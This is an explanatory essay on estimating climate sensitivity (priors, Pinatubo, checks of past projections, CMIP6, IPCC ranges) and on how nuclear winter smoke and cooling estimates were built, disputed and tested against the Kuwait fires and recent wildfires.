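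Changing the prior moved the upper end of the range more than removing any single line of evidence did. Sherwood and colleagues began by treating all values of the feedbacks as equally likely, which is different from treating all sensitivities as equally likely. Sensitivity is between 2 and 4 °C if the planet sheds between 1 and 2 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming, and between 4 and 8 °C if it sheds between 0.5 and 1. A uniform prior on the feedbacks therefore makes the lower range of sensitivity twice as likely as the higher one, while a uniform prior on sensitivity makes it half as likely.

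The choice of prior still matters because the evidence against high values is not strong enough to override it. When the group changed the prior and also dropped the feedback evidence, the range became 2.8 to 5.2 °C. They excluded this result from their outer limits because accepting it would mean discarding much of what physicists know about the climate. The upper limit therefore depends on a judgement, though a reasonable one.

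### Predictions checked against the outcome

All three lines of evidence concern things that had already happened, and scientists who know roughly what answer to expect may be biased towards finding it. Predictions published in advance are harder to adjust to fit the outcome.

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tons of debris into the stratosphere. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues used NASA's climate model to forecast the effect in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992). They assumed that the haze would be nearly twice as thick as that from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. In their simulations, the cooling began in late 1991, was strong enough by mid-1992 to overwhelm the warmth of an El Niño, and peaked late that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *\`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* reported in June 1992 that modellers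 would know within a year or two whether they were right.

*Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, reported a forecast of about half a degree of cooling. Parker, Wilson and colleagues, in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, found that the surface cooled by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. Discover (1994) reported that temperatures were lowest late in 1992 and recovered gradually in 1993, and that summers in the continental interiors were noticeably cool, as Hansen had also predicted. Changes in the winds warmed the northern continents in the two winters after the eruption, but Parker and colleagues note that the model did not fully reproduce this warming.

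Poor measurements helped to rule out Mount Agung's eruption as a test of climate sensitivity. But Hansen, Sato and colleagues point out in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* that scientists observed both the forcing from Pinatubo's eruption and the climate's response better than those of any earlier eruption.

However, Pinatubo's haze, like Agung's, cleared too soon for a full response, so the eruption was a better test of how the model handled a sudden forcing than of the eventual warming. A simple calculation treats the ocean as a layer of water 50 metres deep covering 70 percent of the planet, and assumes that the haze blocks 3 watts per square metre at first and loses 63 percent of its strength each year. The cooling then peaks at 0.34 °C if the climate sensitivity is 2 °C and at 0.42 °C if it is 4 °C, a difference that an El Niño could easily hide.

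Forecasts of global warming take decades to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from eleven early papers and the first three IPCC reports with observed temperatures, starting at each projection's publication and ending no later than 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little.

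A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A model that warmed by 0.6 °C while the forcing rose by 1.2 watts would score 1.85 °C. They compared the score with the same ratio in the real world, and 14 of the 17 projections passed.

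The best-known case is a set of three scenarios that Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Two projected too much warming and the third too little. After the correction, the first two agreed with observations. The third still failed, but its forcing stopped rising after 2000, and the method works poorly when forcing is flat. A 1971 projection failed on both measures because its model had an unusually low sensitivity.

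This is good evidence that the models' physics was broadly right, though 14 out of 17 slightly overstates their success. Several of the projections came from the same model. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero, which is easier when the observations are uncertain. Some of the models from the 1970s also got the temperature right partly by luck. They assumed that the planet warms at once, ignoring the delay caused by the oceans, which made the warming too fast. They also left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak and roughly cancelled the first error.

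The check also requires measuring the forcing afterwards, separately from the temperature. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a temperature projection was wrong because the modeller misjudged how the atmosphere responds to forcing or how much coal would be burned.

### When some of the models ran hot

Since the 1990s, climate modelling groups have run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP. In one, each group abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model. In another, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year. The warming when it has doubled, after about 70 years, is the *transient climate response*, which is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity because the oceans are still warming. Each group also does a control run, which holds carbon dioxide and other outside influences constant, so the simulated planet should stay in balance.

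Running the same experiments on different models exposes faults that a modelling group might otherwise overlook or forgive. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) found that in control runs, some simulated planets steadily gained or lost energy without warming or cooling to match. The discrepancies ranged from about −3 to more than 4 watts per square metre, as large as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. They are steady enough that researchers can subtract them.

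The range of climate sensitivities widened in the sixth round of the project, CMIP6, despite forty years of improvements in computers. Sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous round and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6. According to Hausfather, about 35 percent of the new models were above 4.5 °C, and 18 percent were above 5 °C.

Earlier IPCC reports relied heavily on the spread of the models. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated future warming by combining the models' projections with observed warming and a separate assessment of sensitivity, for which Sherwood and colleagues' work was a major source. The sensitivity assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Simply averaging the models would have given equal weight to those that failed to reproduce past climate, including several of the most sensitive, which had warmed much faster since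 1975 than the real planet.

A model with a sensitivity of 5.6 °C can still be useful for studying how rainfall or sea ice responds to a given amount of warming. The IPCC could therefore keep using such models, but it had to stop treating the number of models that gave a particular sensitivity as evidence for that value.

### The range that would not move

| Year | Assessment | Range |
|---|---|---|
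| 1979 | Charney and colleagues | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990–2001 | First three IPCC assessments | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | Fourth IPCC assessment | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | Fifth IPCC assessment | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | Sixth IPCC assessment | 2.5–4 °C |

In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues offered a sociological explanation for why the estimated range had stayed the same for so long, and called the range an "anchoring device". As Lahn summarises the argument in *Boundary Objects*, climate sensitivity began as a convenient way for modellers to compare their models. Assessment reports then used it to give governments a summary of the danger, and in 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, made it one of the main messages to the first conference of the UN climate treaty. A stable number let modellers, who treated it as a tool, work with officials, who treated it as a fact about the Earth, without the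 two groups first agreeing on what it meant.

They had a point about the range's meaning, because Charney and colleagues had attached no probability to their bounds, but by 2013 the IPCC was using the same two numbers for a range with at least a 66 percent chance of containing the true value. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, whom Hausfather interviewed, thinks the science did improve in between. In his view, the 1979 range was far too narrow for what scientists knew at the time, and later scientists learned more about the climate and became more realistic about their remaining doubts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two changes would cancel out and return the range to exactly 1.5 to 4.5°C, which was probably due in part to habit.

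The IPCC did, however, revise its range as the evidence changed. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013 after several studies of the temperature record produced low estimates. Scientists later worked out why such estimates tend to be low, and in 2021 the IPCC raised the lower end to 2.5 °C. The old range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was also well supported. Sherwood and colleagues found a 93 percent chance that the true value lies within it, and at least 82 percent in all the variations they considered plausible, so the IPCC had, if anything, expressed too little confidence in that range.

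The range may also have influenced the evidence, which would be more damaging. Modellers who got a sensitivity of 6 °C might have assumed they had made a mistake and kept adjusting their model until the answer looked plausible. It is hard to know how often modellers did this in the 1980s and 1990s. Because of this possibility, Sherwood and colleagues did not use the models' sensitivities directly as evidence. By the time of CMIP6, the range evidently did not constrain modellers very much, since so many groups submitted models with sensitivities far outside it.

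### The dispute since 2020

One critic of Sherwood and colleagues reworked their calculation and got a median climate sensitivity of 2.16 °C, with a 66 percent range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C. The critic objected to their subjectively chosen prior and replaced it with one computed by a rule meant to give the data as much influence as possible. The statistical corrections alone would have raised the estimate slightly. It fell because the critic also used different inputs, including newer data and a different allowance for how the forcing grows when carbon dioxide quadruples instead of doubling. Scientists can debate each input separately, which makes the dispute easier to settle.

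By contrast, Hansen and his co-authors argued in 2025 for a higher sensitivity. As Boardman and colleagues summarise their case, the Earth has become darker and absorbs more sunlight, which suggests a strong feedback and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C. That value is also closer to some estimates from ancient climates. Sherwood and colleagues had put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 7 percent, or up to 18 percent with the other prior.

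Some of the newest evidence comes from satellites, which since 2001 have measured the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it emits. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, split the trend in this imbalance into two parts. The Earth is absorbing more sunlight each decade, and because it is warmer it is also emitting more heat. Both trends were weak in models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C, and models at or below 2.93 °C fell outside the satellite range. A sensitivity of 2.5 °C would fit the sunlight trend only if the models underestimated the warming effect of cleaner air by at least 50 percent.

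This is a serious problem for the low estimates, including the critic's, but it is weaker evidence for any particular higher estimate. Earth's absorption of sunlight increased more per degree of warming than in any of the models, so all of them may be missing something. Results from models with sensitivities of 4 °C and above also varied widely.

Bimpiri and colleagues tested models against the size of the imbalance rather than its two components. Of 30 models, 13 matched the satellite average for 2001 to 2025 within the statistical uncertainty, and those with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C did best. Most models underestimated how fast the imbalance was growing, but the difference was just within the margin of error. Hansen's estimate of 4.5 °C is within the 3 to 5 °C range, so this result is not evidence against it.

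Boardman and colleagues used the warming since 1975 to estimate the transient climate response, and tested whether the record heat of 2023 and 2024 changed the estimate. Adding five years of data, including those two, raised it only slightly, to 1.81 °C (90 percent range 1.28 to 2.33 °C). This favours the middle and lower part of the model range for warming this century. The estimate is much weaker evidence about equilibrium climate sensitivity, because slow feedbacks that have barely begun would not show up in fifty years of temperatures.

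All of these studies look for a pattern across models that links something measurable today to future warming, and use the measurement to pick out the better models. Such patterns have often failed. Sherwood and colleagues report a test in which four out of five relationships found in earlier generations of models could not predict sensitivity in the next generation. The pattern that Boardman and colleagues use has a simple physical basis, since a model that has warmed quickly under rising greenhouse gases will probably continue to do so. The link between sensitivity and the size of the energy imbalance is newer, and the next generation of models will be a better test of it.

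The disputed values are all well above the roughly 1.2 °C of warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks. Even the critic's 90 percent range begins at 1.55 °C. Sherwood and colleagues calculate that for the true value to be 1.5 °C or less, clouds would have to dampen the warming, contrary to the satellite evidence. Aerosols would also have to have had almost no cooling effect, or the oceans would have to keep warming much more unevenly than expected. Scientists would probably also have to be wrong about both how cold the ice age was and how warm the Earth was three million years ago.

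The remaining disagreement matters a good deal for estimating the damage, but less for deciding whether to cut emissions. Even if sensitivity were close to 2 °C, the world would have only about ten more years to reach net-zero emissions, according to a study by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues that Hausfather cites.

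## How nuclear winter is calculated

Nuclear winter is roughly the greenhouse effect in reverse, because smoke blocks sunlight but lets most of the infrared out. Modellers can therefore calculate the cooling with much the same physics they use for global warming. Chemists can measure carbon dioxide directly in air samples, but the amount of smoke, called the source term, has to come from a chain of estimates because hundreds of cities have never burned at once.

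The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) writes this chain as a product. A slightly rearranged version is

M = N × A × F × b × e × s,

where N is the number of warheads that set cities alight, A is the area each one burns, F is the fuel per square metre, b is the share of the fuel that burns, e is the smoke per kilogram of burned fuel, and s is the share of the smoke that rain does not wash out at once. The result, M, is the mass of smoke left in the air, usually in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The values below are round numbers for illustration.

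| Link | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| City fires | 1,000 | |
| Area of each fire | 100 km² | 100,000 km² |
| Fuel | 20 kg per m² | 2,000 Tg of fuel |
| Share that burns | half | 1,000 Tg of burned fuel |
| Smoke per kg burned | 40 g | 40 Tg of smoke |
| Share left after rain | half | 20 Tg of smoke |

The estimate of 20 Tg of smoke is the product of four values: the area burned, the fuel per unit area, the smoke per kilogram of fuel and the share of smoke left after rain. If all four were twice as high, the estimate would be 16 times as large, at 320 Tg, though none of the new values would look absurd on its own. If all four were half as high, it would be only 1.25 Tg. If the errors in the four values are unrelated, they tend to partly cancel, and the typical error in the estimate is closer to a factor of four.

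A factor of two per link may understate the uncertainty. The National Research Council committee judged the area uncertain by a factor of 2 to 3, the fuel by 3, the share burned by 2, and the smoke per kilogram by 2 to 3. Multiplied together, these give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 24 to 54.

### What researchers knew about each link

Modellers first choose the size and targets of the war. The committee assumed a war of 6,500 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT), with 1,500 of them on targets in urban areas. It explains in the chapter *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange* that it did not intend this to be the most likely war or the worst one.

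Researchers had two real cases from which to estimate the area a bomb would burn. The Hiroshima bomb, of about 12 kilotons, burned 13 square kilometres. The Nagasaki bomb was larger, at about 20 kilotons, but burned only 7 square kilometres because hills shielded much of the city. Most researchers assumed that everything would ignite where the flash delivered at least 20 calories per square centimetre, and that nothing would ignite where it delivered less. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review by scientists at a US Air Force laboratory, compares this threshold to 20 minutes of midday sunshine in one second. The committee calculated that, with this threshold, about 250 square kilometres would burn per megaton.

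The fuel estimates were further apart. The committee assumed that cities held 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre and that three quarters of it would burn, for a total of 7,500 Tg. Another group, led by the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, started from the stocks of wood, paper, oil and plastic in developed countries and estimated that 2,700 Tg would burn. In 1986 George Bing, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated that all the cities of NATO and the Warsaw Pact held only 7,700 Tg. The committee's war burned half of their urban area, but nearly as much fuel as Bing estimated was in all of it. Surveys from the late 1960s had found an average of 7 kilograms per square metre in the occupied parts of San Jose and 14 in those of Detroit.

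Estimates of smoke yield came mostly from laboratory tests and forest fires. The committee used 30 grams of smoke per kilogram of wood and 60 per kilogram of petroleum products, or 40 on average. Crutzen's group halved the figure for wood and slightly raised the one for petroleum. Muench and colleagues note that scale also matters, since forest fires make about five times as much smoke per kilogram of fuel as wood fires in fireplaces and laboratories.

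Black rain fell on Hiroshima, so rain would certainly wash out some of the smoke. The committee assumed it would remove half, and Crutzen's group assumed a third. Muench and colleagues simulated five large fires with a model of storm clouds, and in most of them rain removed less than 5 percent of the smoke. Using that figure would nearly double the committee's estimate of urban smoke, while Bing's correction would cut it sharply.

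Using its own values, the committee calculated 150 Tg of smoke from cities and 30 Tg from forests. When it halved each of the burned urban area, the fuel and the smoke yield, and left out forest fires, the total fell to about 20 Tg. More extreme values raised the total to 650 Tg. The committee warned that this range covered plausible variations and was not a statistical estimate of its uncertainty.

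Smoke and soot are also different quantities. Soot is the black carbon in smoke and accounts for most of the sunlight that smoke absorbs. The rest of the smoke is largely transparent oils. The committee assumed that a fifth of the smoke was soot, so its 180 Tg of smoke contained roughly 36 Tg of soot.

### From smoke to cold

Rain soon removes smoke near the ground. Muench and colleagues give normal removal rates of about 60 percent a day in the lowest kilometre and 8 percent a day at a height of 10 kilometres. At these rates, 0.2 percent of the low smoke would remain after a week, compared with 56 percent of the high smoke.

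To estimate the height, the National Research Council committee used a formula for hot plumes in still air,

height in km ≈ Q^(1/4) / 5,

where Q is the power of the fire in megawatts. A fire covering 100 square kilometres might release 6 million megawatts, which gives about 10 kilometres. But the formula had been worked out for heat sources of up to 1,000 megawatts, and a burning city is 6,000 times as powerful. The committee spread its smoke evenly from the ground to 9 kilometres and put none in the stratosphere.

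The next step is to calculate how much sunlight the smoke blocks. The *optical depth*, τ, is the mass of smoke per square metre multiplied by its blocking power, for which the committee used 5.5 square metres per gram. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), although some scattered light also reaches the ground. If the 20 Tg of smoke in the example spreads over half the Northern Hemisphere, the optical depth is 0.85 and 43 percent of the direct light gets through, compared with 95 percent for 1.25 Tg and almost none for 320 Tg.

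Once the sky is nearly black, more smoke cannot make it much darker. According to the committee's chapter *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, its figure of 180 Tg of smoke was so far beyond this point that the amount would have to fall to about a quarter of that, 40 or 50 Tg, before the cooling began to shrink quickly. A twofold error in the amount of smoke therefore affects the calculated cooling much less at 300 Tg than at 30 Tg. Extra smoke would still prolong the cold. If rain removes a fixed share each day, twice as much smoke takes one half-life longer to fall to the same level.

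The ground under the smoke cools quickly because it gets little sunlight and still radiates heat. Convection normally links the temperature of the ground to that of the air above, as in Manabe's column model. Smoke breaks this link by absorbing sunlight high up, which leaves warm air on top of cold air. Cold air does not rise through warm air, so convection weakens and much less rain forms to wash the smoke out.

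### The first calculations

Crutzen and John Birks made the first estimate of the smoke in 1982, in a paper subtitled "Twilight at noon". They set out to study how nuclear explosions would affect atmospheric chemistry, and realised that smoke from burning forests and cities would block the sunlight that drives much of that chemistry. They did not calculate the cooling, but they expected most survivors to face famine and disease, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a history of the debate.

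Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, calculated the temperatures by adapting a model of volcanic dust. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after its authors Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. Sagan (1983), in the Parade magazine article *Nuclear Winter*, reported that the model had reproduced the cooling after past eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree. This was a fair test of how the model handled a thin haze, but it did not test how much smoke a burning city produces or what happens when the sky goes dark.

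The TTAPS baseline was a 5,000-megaton war, with a fifth of the explosive power in urban areas. According to Muench and colleagues, the group assumed that 19 kilograms of fuel per square metre would burn and that each kilogram would give off 27 grams of smoke. With 250 square kilometres burned per megaton, cities would produce about 130 Tg of smoke, and forest fires would add more. In the model, average daylight fell to a few percent of normal. The land cooled to about −20 °C after roughly a month and stayed colder than usual for 300 days.

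Like Manabe's model, the TTAPS model was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air. It had no ocean to keep the land warm, no seasons, and no winds to carry smoke away or open gaps in it. The group also skipped the first days, when the smoke would still be in separate plumes, and started with the smoke already spread in an even layer.

TTAPS also included a case in which only 100 megatons were used, all of it on cities. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) put this at 0.8 percent of the explosive power of the world's strategic weapons. The modelled temperature still fell far below freezing. In a similar case, the National Research Council committee calculated that if 100 megatons set fire to 25,000 square kilometres of city centres, and 200 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the fires would make about 100 Tg of smoke. That estimate depends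 largely on the amount of fuel assumed. With Detroit's average of 14 kilograms per square metre, the same fires would make 7 Tg, although a city's centre holds more fuel than its average.

Michael MacCracken in California and Vladimir Aleksandrov in Moscow obtained similar results in 1983. In all three studies, the middle of the continents cooled by tens of degrees. Muench and colleagues gave this agreement little weight as independent confirmation, because the three groups had used the same or similar estimates of smoke, and all of them had so much of it that the sky was nearly black. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen pointed out at the time that an optical depth of 3 would give the same cooling as one of 30.

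### Oceans, seasons and moving smoke

Three-dimensional models could put the smoke over particular continents, next to oceans that cool slowly. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, used such a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They found that temperatures in the interiors of continents could drop well below freezing within days in any season. Their model held the smoke in place, with an absorption optical depth of 3 for one to three weeks, even though they found that the heated air would change the winds enough to spread the smoke far beyond where it started.

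*Nuclear winter* (Malone et al., 1986), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a model in which smoke could move. Sunlight heated the smoke, so it rose. The boundary between the stratosphere and the weather below, which had been above the smoke, re-formed beneath it. Rain had already washed out much of the smoke but could no longer reach the rest, which stayed up much longer than earlier modellers had assumed. The effect was stronger in July than in January, when there is less sunlight to lift the smoke. The smoke's movement therefore made the cold last longer, although the oceans made it less severe.

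The Colorado group then improved how its model handled light and heat. In *Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War Aerosols in General Circulation Model Simulations*, Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987) ran the model with 60 and 180 Tg of smoke in July. Land in the middle latitudes cooled by 15 to 20 °C if the smoke let all infrared through. Real smoke absorbs a little infrared, which keeps some heat in. Including this effect reduced the cooling by 4 to 6 °C, to roughly 10 to 15 °C, which is less than half of what the TTAPS group had calculated.

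Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider took the revised view to a wider audience in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986). People began to speak of "nuclear autumn", and many took this as a refutation of the theory. Seitz declared the theory discredited in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a Wall Street Journal article published in November 1986. Seitz attacked the weakest part of the original case, the claim that as little as 100 megatons could cause a lethal, freezing darkness.

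The word "autumn" understates the cooling that the models still showed. A drop of 10 to 15 °C in July would give Chicago October temperatures while crops are in the field. Some days would also be colder than the average, and one night of frost can kill a rice crop. The new models undermined the idea of months of deep frost across whole continents, and with it the most apocalyptic claims, but the war's effect on the climate remained substantial.

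### Agreement on the cooling, but not on the smoke

The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment published its own assessment, SCOPE 28, in January 1986. Its first volume, *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, assumes a war of about 6,000 megatons and estimates that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first rain, including about 30 Tg of soot. That much soot would block at least 90 percent of the sunlight if it spread over the northern middle latitudes.

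SCOPE expected that a war between spring and early autumn would cool the land under dense patches of smoke by 20 to 40 °C within days. Average summer temperatures across the northern middle latitudes could then fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks, and the monsoon might practically fail. After a winter war, the effect in many places might be little more than a severe winter. Smoke that reached the stable upper air could cool the whole globe by several degrees for months or years, comparable to the cooling of the last ice age.

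By the end of the decade, modellers broadly agreed on what a given mass of smoke would do. Muench and colleagues concluded that newer studies found less cooling for the same amount of soot, but with more certainty. According to Scouras and colleagues, better models in the early 1990s, which joined the atmosphere to an ocean, still predicted that the land would cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C. Modellers could make this progress because they could run different models with the same amount of smoke, as Thompson and colleagues did when they used the National Research Council's figure of 180 Tg. They could also check the models against today's weather and seasons.

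There was no similar progress in estimating the mass of smoke. Muench and colleagues redid the calculation with Bing's fuel figures and got low, middle and high estimates of 8, 69 and 260 Tg before any rain. The corresponding optical depths over half the hemisphere were 0.3, 4 and 19. Smoke at the low estimate would dim the sun noticeably, and at the middle estimate it would make the day very dark.

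The committee and Crutzen's group calculated similar final optical depths, about 6 and 4 respectively, despite very different assumptions. The committee estimated that cities would emit 300 Tg of smoke before rain removed any, while Crutzen's group estimated only 80 Tg. Crutzen's group also assumed less rain and blacker smoke, which offset most of the difference in emissions.

### Sagan, the Pentagon and the end of the research

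Sagan was already famous from television, and he presented the findings as an argument for disarmament. Almost 100 scientists had discussed them at a conference in April 1983. The Parade article announced them to the public on 31 October, before the journal *Science* published the TTAPS paper in December. In Foreign Affairs, a journal read by officials and diplomats, Sagan argued that the superpowers had to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, and called such a cut "elementary planetary hygiene". He put this threshold at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two countries had close to 50,000.

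The threshold was much less certain than it sounded. Cooling falls off quickly below 40 or 50 Tg of smoke, so there is something like a threshold in the mass of smoke. Converting that mass into a number of warheads means working backwards through the calculation, with all its uncertainties, and also knowing the targets. A thousand warheads on missile silos in a desert would start few city fires, but a few hundred on large cities might start a great many.

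Critics charged that the science served political ends. The hostile blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) collects some of their remarks. The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject was "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in memory. Yet Rathjens was among the people Sagan thanked for discussing or reviewing the Foreign Affairs article. Seitz used a line from that article as an epigraph: "Apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence".

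The charge is fair when applied to some of the publicity, especially Sagan's talk of human extinction, which no climate model could establish, but it is less fair when applied to the calculations. In early 1984 the Air Force laboratory, which had no obvious reason to favour campaigners for disarmament, sent scientists to four research centres to ask what other specialists thought. They reported unanimous agreement that the researchers had acted very responsibly, choosing middle values where data were poor.

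Congress ordered the Pentagon to review nuclear winter. As Scouras and colleagues recount, the Pentagon wrote in its March 1985 report that the possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, which it believed the existing policy of deterrence already did. It rejected the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders and allow the United States to relax. It also complained that the Soviet side mostly repeated American research and used it for propaganda.

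President Reagan and the Soviet government also cited nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Reagan used it to argue for a missile defence system, and the Soviet government used it to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues found no definite evidence that it changed either country's policy, partly because the nuclear winter findings could support different policies. For example, someone who thought that deterrence prevented war could accept every number in the TTAPS paper and conclude that deterrence mattered even more.

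Research then faded. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, along with impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science and politics, and the difficulty of reducing the uncertainties. The end of the Cold War cannot be the whole explanation, because by their count publications had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A larger computer could improve the calculation of the cooling, but not the estimate of how much of Detroit would burn. By 1994 hardly anyone was publishing on the subject, and nobody had settled how much smoke a nuclear war would make.

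## Why the amount of smoke reaching the stratosphere is disputed

The closest thing to a public test of nuclear winter came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells during the Gulf War. Scientists on both sides of the dispute published forecasts of the smoke's effects, and within a year they could compare the forecasts with the observed weather.

### The Kuwait oil fires

On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, Sagan said on American television that the effects would resemble those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption led to a "year without a summer" and failed harvests. Zimmer (1992) explains that the main worry was disruption of the Asian monsoon. Each summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises, drawing in damp ocean air that brings rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might fail. Turco calculated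 that the smoke could reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and cool the Middle East by an average of 5 °F (about 3 °C).

*A Weapon Beyond Control*, an opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times that month, made the same case. It said the smoke could cover South Asia, and perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. It acknowledged that this was uncertain, but argued that the danger to Asian harvests was likely enough that both sides should change their war plans.

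Other forecasters expected much smaller effects. Richard Small, at a Californian research firm, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about 3 kilometres. Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, combined a model with satellite observations. They calculated that daytime temperatures would fall by about 10 °C within 200 kilometres of the fires, but that any change in the monsoon would probably be no larger than its normal year-to-year variation. MacCracken, who had calculated in 1983 that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling, now led the researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 news item in *Science*, he expected pollution similar to that on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

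Most of the smoke rose about 3 kilometres, as Small had predicted, and some reached 6. The monsoon did not fail, and the cooling was severe but local. Kuwait was at times 20 °F (11 °C) colder than normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. MacCracken's comparison understated the harm to people living near the fires. Health experts estimated that the pollution would kill 1,000 Kuwaitis over the following year.

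Zimmer reports that the smoke was only about half as dark as scientists had expected, and white at some wells, so sunlight heated it less and it rose less. The particles also mixed with water. In their work on nuclear winter, Sagan, Turco and Crutzen had assumed that oily smoke would repel water, so 75 to 90 percent of it would escape the rain. Firefighters also worked faster than expected, putting out the last of 650 fires on 6 November, whereas some early estimates had allowed three years.

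The outcome of the Kuwait oil fires was evidence against the forecast's assumptions about how dark the smoke would be and how much of it rain would remove. Turco called comparisons with nuclear winter irrelevant, and the fires produced less than 1 percent of the smoke that a full nuclear war would. That difference doesn't fully excuse the forecast, because Turco had used the same methods with smaller numbers.

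The Kuwait oil fires provided much less evidence about how high smoke would rise from a burning city. The National Research Council's fourth-root formula implies that one fire as powerful as all 650 wells combined would send its smoke about five times as high as a single well would. The fires also didn't test how the climate responds once dense smoke has spread around the world.

### Wildfire smoke that did rise

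In August 2017, forest fires in western Canada produced five huge storm clouds at nearly the same time, and these carried smoke into the lower stratosphere. Pengfei Yu, the climate scientist Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues simulated this smoke with the climate model they use to study nuclear war. According to Yulsman's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*, sunlight heated the smoke, making it rise from 11 to 23 kilometres within two months. Satellites could still detect it eight months after the fires.

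Robock concluded that this natural experiment validated the earlier research on regional nuclear wars. It did validate the part about smoke that has reached the stratosphere, which can climb much further by absorbing sunlight. The model reproduced this climb. But the storm clouds had already carried the Canadian smoke to 11 kilometres, above most of the rain, while most of the Kuwaiti smoke started at about 3 kilometres. The two cases are compatible if sunlight lifts dark smoke only when it starts high enough to escape the rain.

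The Canadian plume was also small, with about 300,000 tons of smoke, of which 6,000 tons, or 2 percent, was soot. The usual figure for a war between India and Pakistan is 5 million tons (5 Tg) of soot, more than 800 times as much. Some simulations of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure soot. The National Academies committee expects pure soot to rise much faster and higher than a mixture, and to stay up longer, but it considers the proportion of soot in smoke from a burning city unknown.

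The committee used a larger set of fires, in Australia in 2019 and 2020, to estimate what share of wildfire smoke reaches the stratosphere. It calculated that they emitted 7.5 ± 5 Tg of particles. Three studies of satellite data put the amount in the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg. The committee combined these figures in a Monte Carlo simulation and found an average share of 28 ± 27 percent. Dividing the average of the three satellite figures, 1.1 Tg, by 7.5 Tg gives 15 percent. The simulated average is higher because random draws with very low emissions produce very large shares. Even for the best-observed fires of this kind, the estimated share therefore ranges from almost none of the smoke to about half.

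### Similar wars, different results

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a much smaller war. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007) modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on subtropical cities and found that cooling and reduced rainfall would last for years. Later groups modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan each use 50 bombs of 15 kilotons. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its original amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies.

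Coupe and colleagues (2019) started with 150 Tg of soot for a full war between the United States and Russia. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, quotes a 2007 finding by Robock's group that the cooling from such a war could equal or exceed that at the coldest point of the last ice age.

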